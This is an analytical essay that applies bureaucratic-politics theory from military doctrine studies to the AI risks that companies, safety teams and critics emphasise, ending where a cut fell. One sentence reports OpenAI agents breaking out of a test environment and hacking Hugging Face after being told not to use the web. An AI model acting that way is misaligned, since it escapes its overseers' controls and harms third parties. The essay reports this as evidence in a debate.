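# Organizational interest and the AI risks that companies, safety teams and governments emphasize

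## What bureaucratic politics predicts, and how well it explained military doctrine

Organizational interest is what an organization gains or loses in money, staff, autonomy, standing or legal exposure. Political scientists who study ministries and armed forces have long argued that it shapes what officials regard as dangerous, so that airmen tend to see threats that call for bombers and admirals tend to see threats that call for ships. Their theory, called bureaucratic politics, is that people's positions on policy follow from the office or organization they belong to.

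Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish assessments of how dangerous those systems are and propose ways to control them, as do the companies' safety teams (staff whose job is to find or reduce risks from the company's models), academics, campaigners and government agencies. These groups stress different dangers. Some fear that a terrorist will build a biological weapon with a model's help, or that a model will escape its developers' control, while others put lost jobs, surveillance or discrimination first. Each of these is a threat model, meaning an account of what could go wrong, by whose action and by what path. The choice of threat model largely determines the choice of safeguards. The question is whether an institution's position predicts which threat model it adopts and which safeguards it favors. Armed forces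 are the place to start because scholars have been testing this idea on them for half a century, with mixed results.

### Allison's models

The best-known statement of the theory is *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. In October 1962 American officials discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade. Allison explained these events using three models. Under the usual "rational actor" model, the analyst treats a government as if it were one person who lists the options, works out the consequences and picks the best. Under the "organizational process" model, government actions are the output of large organizations following standard routines. Under the "governmental politics" model, which is what most people now mean by bureaucratic politics, decisions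 result from bargaining among officials who hold different posts, see different sides of the problem and have unequal power.

Organizational routine is easy to confuse with organizational politics, and the Cuban missile crisis had examples of both. Kennedy's advisers wanted to know whether aircraft could destroy the missiles while hitting little else. The Air Force had no plan for that, only one for a large air attack as part of an invasion. Its officers therefore talked of some 500 sorties when there were only about 40 known missile sites, as Krasner (1972) recounts in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*. The Air Force also classed the missiles as "mobile", so its commander would not promise to hit them all. A week later, civilian experts found that moving them would take days, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. Routine is enough to explain this advice, and the officers need not have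 been trying to gain anything for the Air Force. The dispute over the reconnaissance flight that found the missiles, however, was about territory. Officials agreed on October 4 to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, and the Central Intelligence Agency and the Air Force then spent days arguing over whose pilots should fly it.

Allison summed up the political model with the aphorism "where you stand depends on where you sit." The stock example is the fight over the B-36 bomber in the late 1940s, in which officials took the positions expected of people in their posts. Admiral Radford testified that the plane was a bad gamble with national security, while Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, said it could destroy targets that armies might need years to reach.

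Allison's claim is narrower than the slogan. He held that a person's seat reliably predicts their stand on "large classes of issues", and gave budgets and procurement as examples. On other issues, officials bring old commitments, personal debts and sensitivities to certain issues, which Allison called baggage. *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (Rhodes, 1994) points out that Allison allowed that officials' bias toward their own organization may not be conscious, since people who spend a career in a service tend to conclude that the country needs it to be strong.

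### Why armed services should prefer to attack

A theory that predicts only that generals will want more money is not worth much. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) draws a riskier prediction from bureaucratic politics. Military doctrine is the part of a state's security strategy that settles which forces to have and how to use them. The book sorts doctrines into three kinds. An offensive doctrine aims to disarm the opponent, as Germany tried to do with fast tank attacks in 1940. A defensive doctrine aims to deny the opponent what it wants, as France tried to do with the Maginot Line, its belt of border fortresses. A deterrent doctrine threatens to make aggression painful even if the state cannot stop it. Switzerland's army could not hold the whole country against a large invader, but it could punish the invader severely for entering and staying.

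Posen argued that armed services, left to themselves, should lean toward the offensive kind. The reasons come from what organizations in general want:

- Resources. Attacking usually takes larger and more expensive forces than holding ground, so a service with an offensive mission can justify a bigger budget.
- Autonomy. Plans for an attack are intricate and secret, and civilians find them hard to judge or to alter at short notice.
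- Less uncertainty. An attacker chooses the time and place and fights by a plan its officers have rehearsed, whereas a defender has to respond to somebody else's.

The last reason is important because soldiers work under more uncertainty than most officials do. According to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Posen named several sources of this uncertainty in a later essay, including domestic politics, interference by the civilians who control resources, the differing motives of the organization's own members, and how rarely an army can practice realistically. An offensive doctrine removes some of this uncertainty by letting officers impose their plan on a battle. This explains why a service might prefer attack even where fortresses would bring in as much money.

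Stephen Van Evera (2001), in *Militarism*, a draft book chapter, extended the argument from doctrine to beliefs. He argued that militaries exaggerate the hostility of other states, the ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first to persuade civilians that force is more necessary or more useful than it is. The danger, in his view, is that civilians will then use force.

Van Evera also argued that organizational interest should influence members more strongly in some organizations than in others. Doctors and lawyers can sell their skills to many buyers, but army officers have only one. Most officers also face retirement in mid-life unless the service grows enough to promote them, so their prospects depend on its budget. The theory may apply less well to AI companies, because AI researchers can change employers far more easily than army officers can, although owning shares in the company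 may still tie their interests to it.

### The evidence in its favor

The classic case is Europe before the First World War. Jack Snyder, in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), asked why the continental armies planned to attack when the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had shown how much entrenchment and accurate fire helped the defender. Easy defense should have made Europe fairly stable, but the plans to attack made every state fear invasion. Scholars call the armies' faith in attack the cult of the offensive. Van Evera (1984) argued that it was a main cause of the war, because states that think conquest is easy and striking first is an advantage have reason to hurry.

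Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive* traces the bias through the war plans of France, Germany and Russia, and argues that it pushed planners toward offense even when they meant only to protect their own country. One chapter treats French strategy "as an institutional defense". French officers held that only long-serving professionals could carry out an attack and that reservists were fit for defense at best. Republican politicians, who distrusted the officer corps after the Dreyfus affair, wanted to rely more on reservists. An offensive doctrine therefore gave the officers an argument for keeping the kind of army they already had.

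This is good evidence, though less conclusive than it looks. Scott Sagan objected in 1986 that the great powers had political reasons to attack. France could not help its ally Russia by sitting behind fortifications, and Russia could not protect Serbia that way either. Sagan added that the German plan came close to working, so calling it unreasonable partly reflects hindsight. If alliances required offensive plans, the great powers might have adopted them even if their armies had not preferred them.

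Comparisons among the services of a single country avoid this problem, because the services share the same allies and enemies. Van Evera's chapter lists many. In the 1930s the US Navy favored a forward strategy in East Asia, which needed a large fleet, and the US Army favored defending the continent, which needed a large army. Japan's army wanted to confront the Soviet Union to the north, while its navy wanted to advance south. In Germany before 1914, Admiral Tirpitz demanded huge sums for a battle fleet that would supposedly keep Britain out of a continental war, but General Schlieffen's plan for that war did not use the fleet at all. During the Cold War the US Army was more open than the other services to limits on long-range nuclear weapons, which belonged to the Air Force and Navy, and less open to limits on missile defenses and short-range nuclear weapons, which were its own. Within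 the Air Force, officers in charge of tactical aircraft showed more interest than bomber commanders in a strategy that called for tactical aircraft.

Van Evera chose these examples to support his argument and does not say how many disputes did not fit it. Still, the examples suggest that organizational position has at least some influence.

The missile gap is the most instructive example. In the late 1950s many Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The services had access to much the same intelligence, but according to Van Evera, the Air Force estimated a larger gap than the Army and Navy did, and a large gap justified its budget claims. Threat assessments can seldom be checked against an independent count, but these could, and the United States turned out to be ahead. American satellites began to photograph the Soviet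 Union in August 1960, and in September 1961 the intelligence agencies' joint estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers able to reach the United States.

Each service's estimate of Soviet missile numbers favored its own budget. The Air Force, which had the most to gain from alarm, gave the highest estimate and was the furthest off. But the Army and Navy, whose estimates were closer to the truth, also held the view that suited them. Knowing each service's interest would have helped an observer in 1959 guess which way its estimate would lean, but not how many missiles the Soviets had.

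### The evidence against it

The theory explains militaries' interest in budgets better than it explains their attitude to war. Its crudest version, held by writers from Tocqueville to Schumpeter, fails. It says that soldiers want war because war brings promotions and budgets. Van Evera, though a critic of military influence, found no evidence that militaries profit from war as organizations or believe that they do, and no clear pattern of officers being innately more warlike than civilians. Military leaders tried to restrain Hitler, Mussolini and the Finnish government of 1939. Where officers did press hard for war, as in Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, Van Evera thinks they had probably come to believe their own propaganda.

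Posen's evidence also counts against the organizational argument. *The Sources of Military Doctrine* compares it with balance of power theory, which holds that states watch one another and adjust to the threats they face, in France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. The services' preferences shaped doctrine most when danger seemed remote. When danger grew, civilian leaders stepped in and overrode them. Britain's Royal Air Force is the clearest example. As the organizational argument predicts, its leaders believed in bombers, which gave them a mission independent of the army and navy, and they resisted ministers who wanted to move money to fighters. Contrary to the argument, the ministers largely prevailed, and the fighters won the Battle of Britain in 1940. The Air Staff remained opposed and, by Van Evera's account, tried as late as May 1940 to shut down the Spitfire and Hurricane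 production lines.

Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) goes further and disputes that armies prefer offense. The French army of the 1920s and 1930s had a fair amount of freedom over its doctrine, and chose defense. Kier explains this by the army's culture. Under pressure from the left, which feared a professional army as a threat to the republic, France cut conscription to one year in 1928. French officers were convinced that one-year conscripts could not carry out offensive operations, so they planned to defend. Other armies have thought short-service soldiers capable of attacking. In Snyder's account of 1914, the same French army held much the same belief about who could attack but adopted an offensive doctrine, so a general preference for offense cannot explain both cases. A defender of the theory could reply that in each period the officers were protecting their idea of a proper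 army. That may well be right, but identifying that interest requires detailed knowledge of the particular army.

Krasner criticized Allison on different grounds, arguing that officials often do not take the positions their offices would predict. In the missile crisis the military urged force, in what Krasner called "Pavlovian fashion", but the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, took a much more pacific line. In the debates over Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, the Secretary of Defense argued for diplomacy while the Secretary of State defended the military's prerogatives. Some of Kennedy's most important advisers, such as his brother Robert, were loyal to the president and not to any department. The president also picks the department heads, generally from among people who share his outlook, and can dismiss them. Krasner attributes only five of the ten days of the U-2 delay to squabbling, and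 the rest to engine failure and bad weather.

Most of these exceptions involve senior officials. Unlike career officers, who owe their jobs to a service, political appointees owe theirs to a president, so an appointee who departs from the organization's position does little to weaken the theory. Krasner also conceded that bureaucracies can get their way where the president is not paying attention, and found Allison more convincing on how officials carry out decisions than on how leaders make them. Krasner's moral objection still stands, which is that if the bureaucracy decides policy, nobody is to blame for it, and Krasner thought leaders would find that convenient.

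The most careful quantitative test is Rhodes's, and it went badly for the theory. Rhodes picked a case where bureaucratic politics should matter as much as it ever does, namely how the US Navy divides its money among aircraft, submarines and surface ships. Officers in the Navy belong to branches, or "unions", built around these. The top officer, the chief of naval operations, comes from one of them and has great say over the budget. Rhodes took the share of the procurement budget that went to aircraft in each fiscal year from 1956 to 1988 and fitted an equation of this form:

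aircraft share = constant + *a* × (aviator is chief) + *b* × (submariner is chief) + *c* × (country is at war) + *d* × (year)

The terms for the chief and for war equal 1 when the description holds and 0 otherwise. Chiefs from surface ships are the baseline, so *a* measures how much more of the budget went to aircraft under an aviator than under a surface officer. If chiefs favor the branch they come from and get their way, *a* should be clearly above zero, but it was not. The only statistically significant result was a slow decline in the share going to aircraft, whoever was in charge. Rhodes ran similar tests on the tonnage of new ships and the make-up of the fleet, and the theory did no better. If anything, a smaller share of new construction went to submarines under submariners.

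Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a surface officer who became chief in 1970, claimed to have corrected an overemphasis on aviation under his three predecessors. In Rhodes's figures, the aircraft share averaged 34.5 percent under Zumwalt and 35.5 percent under the three predecessors, a difference too small to be meaningful. Under the last of the three it was 31.6 percent, lower than under Zumwalt. People inside an organization can sincerely believe that branch loyalty drives its decisions and still be wrong. Rhodes got better predictions from ideas, above all from the view of naval war as a contest between battle fleets, which American officers had learned from the historian Alfred Thayer Mahan.

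Rhodes's result is strong evidence against the claim that interests decide outcomes, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they influence opinions. Rhodes measured spending, which also depends on Congress, civilian secretaries, programs begun years earlier and much else, so an aviator could strongly favor aircraft and still fail to shift the total. Fewer than a dozen men held the post in the period, and the submariners among them took over only after the retirement of Admiral Rickover, a powerful advocate of submarines, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. The claim about opinions matters more for AI, since the question is what institutions warn about and recommend.

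The theory also has problems in its internal logic. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined all three models and concluded that they "require substantial reformulation". The theory is still useful as a rule of thumb, because position is a decent guide to what career staff will favor on budgets, missions and equipment, though a poor one to what leaders will think about war and peace.

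### Four routes from position to threat model

An institution might stress the risks one would expect from its position for at least four reasons. How much an outsider should discount what it says depends on which reason applies.

In the simplest case, deliberate messaging, people say what serves the organization, whether or not they believe it. Van Evera quotes a senior US officer who said of budget requests, "I'll ask for all I think I can get", and a Japanese admiral who declared in 1934 that even war with the United States was acceptable if it would get the navy a budget. A sign of deliberate messaging is a gap between what people say in public and what they say or do in private.

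Motivated reasoning is sincere belief that leans toward a convenient conclusion. Allison's career officials are an example, because they had come to see the health of their service and the safety of the nation as the same thing. Studies of auditors and industry-funded drug trials suggest that the problem extends well beyond government. Private documents will not expose motivated reasoning, because they match the public ones. Messaging can also turn into motivated reasoning when officers repeat an argument to civilians so often that they persuade themselves, which Van Evera calls "blowback."

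Selection happens when people who already hold a belief start, join, rise in or leave an organization. The strategist Bernard Brodie suggested that people inclined toward force choose military careers, and Krasner's point about presidents and their appointees describes selection from above. If an air force is full of people who believed in bombing before they enlisted, its budget did not cause their belief, which may be right or wrong. The budget may still determine how many believers the air force can hire and how widely they are heard.

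An organizational frame is the set of routines and measures through which an organization sees problems. Because of its frame, an organization can overlook a risk even when nobody gains from the omission. The best example is in Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004). For decades American nuclear planners estimated a bomb's damage from its blast alone and left out fire, although a large bomb over a city could start fires that would burn well beyond the reach of the blast. Eden traces the omission to the Second World War, when American planners learned to estimate what high explosive would do to particular buildings. After 1945 experts in the same tradition got money to study blast, ran tests and wrote manuals that planners could use to look up blast damage. Nobody did the same work for fire, and planners set it aside as too unpredictable.

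Eden's explanation for why planners left out fire doesn't depend on a motive. Self-interest could explain either choice: leaving out fire makes each bomb look weaker, so the Air Force needs more bombs, but a service that has staked its future on bombing also gains by showing that its bombs destroy more. The sign of a frame is that an organization overlooks what its instruments don't measure, even where correcting the omission would help it. Staff at an AI company who mostly test what a model can do in a laboratory might, in good faith, overlook harms that appear only after millions of people have used it.

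### Naming the interest in advance

The two stories about fire illustrate the worst weakness of interest explanations, which is that a clever person can nearly always find one. Rhodes had this problem with the submariners and admitted that "plausible Model III post hoc rationalizations can be made for whatever we find" (Model III is Allison's governmental politics). The interest explanation of the missile gap has the same weakness. A small gap suited the Navy because it weakened the Air Force's claim on the budget. But a large gap would have helped the Navy make the case for the missile submarines it was building, which were hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so its interests could also have explained a high estimate from Navy intelligence.

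Even when it seems obvious that an organization wants a bigger budget, it may be unclear whether it cares more about dollars or its share of spending. Kennedy's first budget gave the Air Force about 4 percent more money but a smaller share of defense spending. The Air Force's leaders were furious, which puzzled civilians in the Pentagon. An analyst who had defined the Air Force's interest as dollars would have wrongly predicted that its leaders would be content.

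Explanations based on organizational interest are especially hard to test with AI companies. When a company warns of catastrophe, a critic can say it is advertising its product's power or seeking rules that smaller rivals can't afford to meet, and when it is reassuring, that it is protecting sales and trying to avoid lawsuits. Either explanation may be true of a given company at a given time. But anyone who accepts both after the fact can account for every statement a company might make, and so learns nothing from any of them.

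The remedy is to specify in advance which organization and which of its interests are involved, which risks and safeguards that interest should favor, and what would count as a failed prediction. If two interests conflict and we can't tell which is stronger, the theory makes no prediction, so neither outcome should count as a success. Applying Posen's account of armies to an AI company gives roughly the following prediction, which could prove false. The company's staff would stress dangers that they can measure and that its own products or procedures can reduce. They would prefer safeguards that leave the company in charge of its plans, and they would say less about dangers whose remedy is to sell less or to let outsiders decide.

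### Three tests for AI

The military record suggests three things to check.

1. *Do institutions that face the same evidence differ in the direction of their interests?* This is the missile gap test. It is harder to run on AI, because the evidence is seldom the same. Company staff see unreleased models and internal incidents that academics do not, and a difference of opinion may come from what they know. There is also no satellite: nobody can yet count the catastrophes that a model would have caused. The test works best where insiders and outsiders judge the same published result or the same model.

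2. *Do views change when position changes?* If a researcher's estimate of a risk moves after joining a company, or after leaving it, position may be doing the work. If the estimate was there all along, selection is the better explanation. People also learn things in a new job, so a change proves little by itself. A change toward whatever the new employer finds convenient, among many people and on many questions, would be much harder to put down to learning.

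3. *Does each institution favor the safeguard that it supplies?* The services did this quite regularly, with bombers, fleets and missile defenses. An innocent reading is available here as well, since people who build a tool tend to know best what it can do, and may have built it because they thought it was needed. More telling is what they think of safeguards that others would supply, and above all of those that would give somebody else the power to stop their work.

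## The view that AI companies exaggerate danger because it pays

The most popular explanation based on organizational interest is that AI companies warn of catastrophe because the warnings make them money. Critics made this argument forcefully in September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at the company, publicly put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent.

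In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour read AI insiders' warnings of danger as claims that their own work is "maximally important and demands unprecedented investment." The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx wrote in *The media has the AI threat all wrong* (2026) that the extinction scenario conveniently makes chatbots "appear far more capable than they are in practice" and distracts regulators from harms that are already happening. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning could be "both alarmist and advertising."

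Not all of these writers accuse anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not." Seymour also explains that people who fear AI build it because they think that if conscientious people don't, worse people will. That makes the view more plausible but limits what it explains. If the fear is sincere, profit may explain why a company lets its staff voice it in public, but not why they feel it. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is "demonstrably false" that the warnings are a publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades older than Anthropic or OpenAI. He did allow, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

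The view also combines two claims, that companies exaggerate the danger and that they do so because it pays. Evidence of profit supports only the second, since a vaccine maker can profit from warning about a real epidemic. Seymour argues separately for the first, on the grounds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. On this account, researchers talk of a model's "goals" because doing so helps them predict its output, and people who warn of danger then treat these goals as real causes that could produce further ones, such as self-preservation. Leigh Phillips, also on the political left, replied in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) by pointing to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although people had told them not to use the web. Software can do that without an inner life, so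 the argument about goals does not settle how dangerous the models are.

### From "criti-hype" to the sales pitch

Seymour calls all this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel, however, was criticizing journalists and academics, at least in the passages that appear in Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. He says they accept entrepreneurs' predictions of enormous change, present the benefits as risks, and, in the academics' case, win grants to study those risks. His criticism would therefore apply to some university researchers who study AI's harms as much as to company staff.

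Other writers had argued that alarm about a technology can help the firm that sells it. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes Joseph Bernstein's argument that panic over disinformation supported Facebook's pitch to advertisers, since a site that could swing an election should also be good at selling things. It also quotes Brian Merchant, who made the same argument about OpenAI in the *Los Angeles Times*. Merchant wrote that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises."

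AI companies now accuse each other of exaggerating danger for profit. In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Anthropic was using "fear-based marketing" to promote Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic said had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared this to building a bomb and then offering people a shelter for $100 million. Altman had himself signed the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

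### Danger as advertising

The writer Brian Phillips, quoted in ayjay (2026), thinks talk of danger helps AI companies because they are selling a story about transformational power, and a company that can end the world "controls the future." Most products do not sell better for being deadly, and Phillips notes that Ford's chief executive does not give speeches about how lethal a new pickup will be. Serazio extends the argument to customers: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails."

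Exaggerating danger benefits a company and its shareholders only if they gain more from looking powerful than they lose from looking reckless. That is most plausible when the dangerous skill is also the useful one, as with Mythos, since security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws in software. It is less plausible for warnings that a model might escape its owners' control, because few customers want a model that disobeys. The extinction warnings of September 2026 were mostly about loss of control. Coxon's warning also covered OpenAI, so any promotional benefit would have extended to a rival.

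Critics often point to the timing of the warnings. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses them alongside the companies' record fundraising, and in *Selling You The End Of The World*, Karl Bode expects the warnings to get louder as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public. But timing is weak evidence, because both companies have raised money so often that almost any warning would fall near a funding round, and a sincere person would also speak up when a new model appears.

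If companies warn of danger as a form of advertising, they should stress dangers that make their AI look capable over those that make it look unreliable, and they should sound more alarmed in front of investors than in internal documents. Sincere warnings should show neither pattern. The advertising explanation fails if warnings lead buyers and investors to pay less and companies keep issuing them anyway.

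No study appears to have measured whether warnings raise an AI company's valuation or sales. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at the claim that talk of extinction increases investment and found "no evidence that it has." Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so the conclusion suits that author's employer, but their point about cause and effect is still sound.

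Experiments support part of this view, that warnings of catastrophe make AI seem more powerful. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines to participants in three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. Those who read about AI catastrophe afterward rated AI as more capable of causing one, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The view also needs evidence that such readers think AI more useful or would pay more for it, and the study reports nothing on what people would buy or invest in. Investors reward some grand claims. According to Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, many urge founders to present the most ambitious picture of their product that they can. It is unclear whether investors also reward claims about danger.

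Financial theory gives a reason to doubt that exaggerating danger pays. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who buy AI stocks partly as insurance against losing out to AI, which raises the stocks' price. The risk of extinction partly offsets this increase, because extinction is most likely in the futures where AI produces enormous growth, and investors who don't survive can't use their gains. The model doesn't refute the view that warnings work as advertising, because a warning might also raise investors' estimate of what AI will earn if everyone survives.

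### Danger as a case for rules that suit large firms

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the firms they regulate rather than the public. Accusations that AI companies were seeking it spread in 2023. In May of that year, Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In June, the investor Marc Andreessen responded in the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* by comparing the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists sincerely supported and bootleggers got rich from. He cast AI chief executives as the bootleggers, saying they wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software.

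LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay in February and in October accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Two years later David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said Anthropic had a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The charge has since spread to Europe. In Atlantico's *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026), Marcel Salathé of the Swiss university EPFL links talk of catastrophe to regulatory capture and says the real danger is that Europe will miss the AI revolution.

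Several of these accusers stood to lose from strict rules. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups. Meta was giving away its models for anyone to run, which a licensing system might have stopped. Its AI leaders called fears of extinction "ridiculous" while people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI voiced them, according to OODA Loop. Sacks served an administration that wanted light regulation. People's positions therefore predict who accuses AI companies of seeking regulatory capture at least as well as they predict who warns of danger, although the accusation may still be true.

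Large firms would gain because small competitors would be less able to afford the fixed costs of regulation. Suppose the law requires every developer, whatever its size, to run safety tests that cost $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay, but one with $5 million would have to close. A company that used talk of danger to obtain such a law would probably want it to cover small developers and open models, and would oppose exemptions for them. Someone who sincerely feared the most powerful models would be content with rules for the few firms able to build them.

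The capture account is less plausible if the companies that warn most also support rules that bind them and spare smaller rivals. Their lobbying records can show whether they do. Even then, a rule that applies only above a certain size could hurt a rival that is about to reach that size, or a large developer of open models, which can't control what people do with a model once they have downloaded it.

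In another version of the charge, companies favor weak rules. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several ways that talk of extinction can benefit companies. One is that they may call for regulation of extremely dangerous systems to avoid regulation of the less dangerous ones they already sell. This may well happen. But if a critic counts both strict and lax proposals as signs of capture, no proposal could count against the charge. An analyst who can explain either a high or a low Navy estimate of the missile gap has the same problem.

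No evidence has turned up so far that an AI company's warnings have led to a rule that gave it an advantage over its rivals. One prominent attempt at regulation failed in 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that one objection to the bill was that it overlooked smaller, specialized models. Because the burden would have fallen mainly on big developers, a big developer seeking to profit from regulation would not have asked for this bill.

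### Danger as a distraction

Marx's main complaint is that journalists and politicians repeat executives' predictions when they should be pursuing cases like the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to the press reports that Marx cites, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over violent scenarios but decided not to tell the authorities, and the shooter planned the attack with a second account.

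Critics differ on which harm is being neglected. Marx's *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) puts environmental damage first. Ioan Marc Jones, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), an article for a British campaign group, mentions copyright theft and bias as well, but calls the threat of AI-built bioweapons "very real". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) names lost jobs and the concentration of power. *Nature*'s editors made the general argument in a 2023 editorial, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that editorial.

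In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. They defended their product by casting doubt on a harm, whereas Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies defend theirs by filling the debate with talk of future harms.

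Companies that already face lawsuits or regulation over present harms have the most to gain from distracting people with warnings about extinction. They gain only if attention is so limited that time spent on extinction reduces the time spent on issues such as copyright or pollution. The distraction account therefore fails if the warnings leave concern about present harms unchanged or increase it. If the account is right, these companies should discuss remote dangers in detail and say little about current ones, whereas someone who sincerely feared extinction would have no reason to keep quiet about energy use.

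Researchers have most directly tested the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, and they found little support for it. Hoes and Gilardi gave each participant five headlines about catastrophic risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or none. Those who read about catastrophe did not consistently worry less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result was of borderline statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

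The experiments measured the opinions of people who had just read a few headlines. Critics worry more about how legislators spend their time, which is harder to study. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Those examples predate the much louder warnings of 2026. But British Columbia sued OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge in September 2026, during the coverage Marx objects to, so the warnings did not stop that government from acting on a present harm.

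### How the three mechanisms conflict

A company would struggle to profit from advertising, regulatory capture and distraction at the same time. Regulatory capture requires legislators to take the warnings seriously enough to pass laws, but the warnings are less useful as advertising if those laws slow sales. Phillips reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules. Such a law would presumably make shares in a company that promised superintelligence worth much less.

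Warnings can also damage a company's reputation. In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport called them "doom trolling" and compared them to Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. But his *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* treats the employees' statements almost as a confession by people who believe they are building a weapon of mass destruction and have no interest in stopping.

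In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus suggests that people who had spent years calling AI the hinge of history had not considered what a government that believed them would do. He describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones without human control, and how the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, made a deal with OpenAI's Sam Altman instead.

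The three mechanisms fit together best when a company warns about systems that do not exist yet and asks for rules that would apply only to those systems. Investors hear that the company's future systems will be powerful, the rules cost it nothing this year, and legislators spend their time on a distant problem. If this combined account is right, the company will resist any rule that would delay a model it is ready to sell. If the company supported such a rule, or held back a finished model at a significant loss to itself, that would be strong evidence against the account.

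## The view that AI companies play down the risks their business creates

The opposite view also appeals to companies' financial interests. Because AI companies make money by selling access to their models, they have reason to talk about dangers that come from elsewhere, such as terrorists, hostile governments or models that nobody has built yet, and to say little about harms from their current products, their competition with one another and their growing power. On this view, the risks a company leaves out matter more than the ones it warns about. Both views could be true of the same company, since it can exaggerate one danger and play down another.

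The strongest version of this view is that companies know about the harm and carry on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI developers to the tobacco companies, which learned from their own research that cigarettes cause cancer and kept marketing them for decades. A weaker version, which economics mostly supports, is that companies may not know about the harm, because a company may never pay for research into a harm that costs it nothing.

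### Harms that the seller does not pay for

If someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a woman without her consent, she is harmed even though she never bought anything from the company that built it. Economists call such a harm an externality. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this example in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks to which more than 100 experts contributed. They add that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. When a harm is spread across many people, each victim may lose too little to justify a lawsuit. When it is delayed, the executives who profited may have left the company before it appears.

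Suppose an extra month of safety tests would cost a company $50 million, mostly in lost sales, and prevent $200 million in expected harm. The public should want the tests. But if customers and courts make the company bear only 10 percent of the harm, the tests save it just $20 million, and a company that cares only about profit will skip them. In general, it will run the tests only if

cost of testing < share of the harm the company pays for × harm prevented

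The company can skip the tests even if its estimate of the harm is perfectly accurate.

How much business a company loses by testing for longer also depends on its rivals. If every company waits a month, few customers can go elsewhere, but a company that waits alone may lose them to a less cautious competitor. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call this a collective action problem, since all the companies might prefer to go slower and yet each does better by hurrying. This is a problem only if releasing first brings some advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and cite research suggesting that companies that enter a market late often do better.

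This explains why a company might spend too little on safety. It might also say too little about a risk, because a company with no plan to pay for reducing a harm has little reason to study it, and publicity about the harm may attract regulators.

### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

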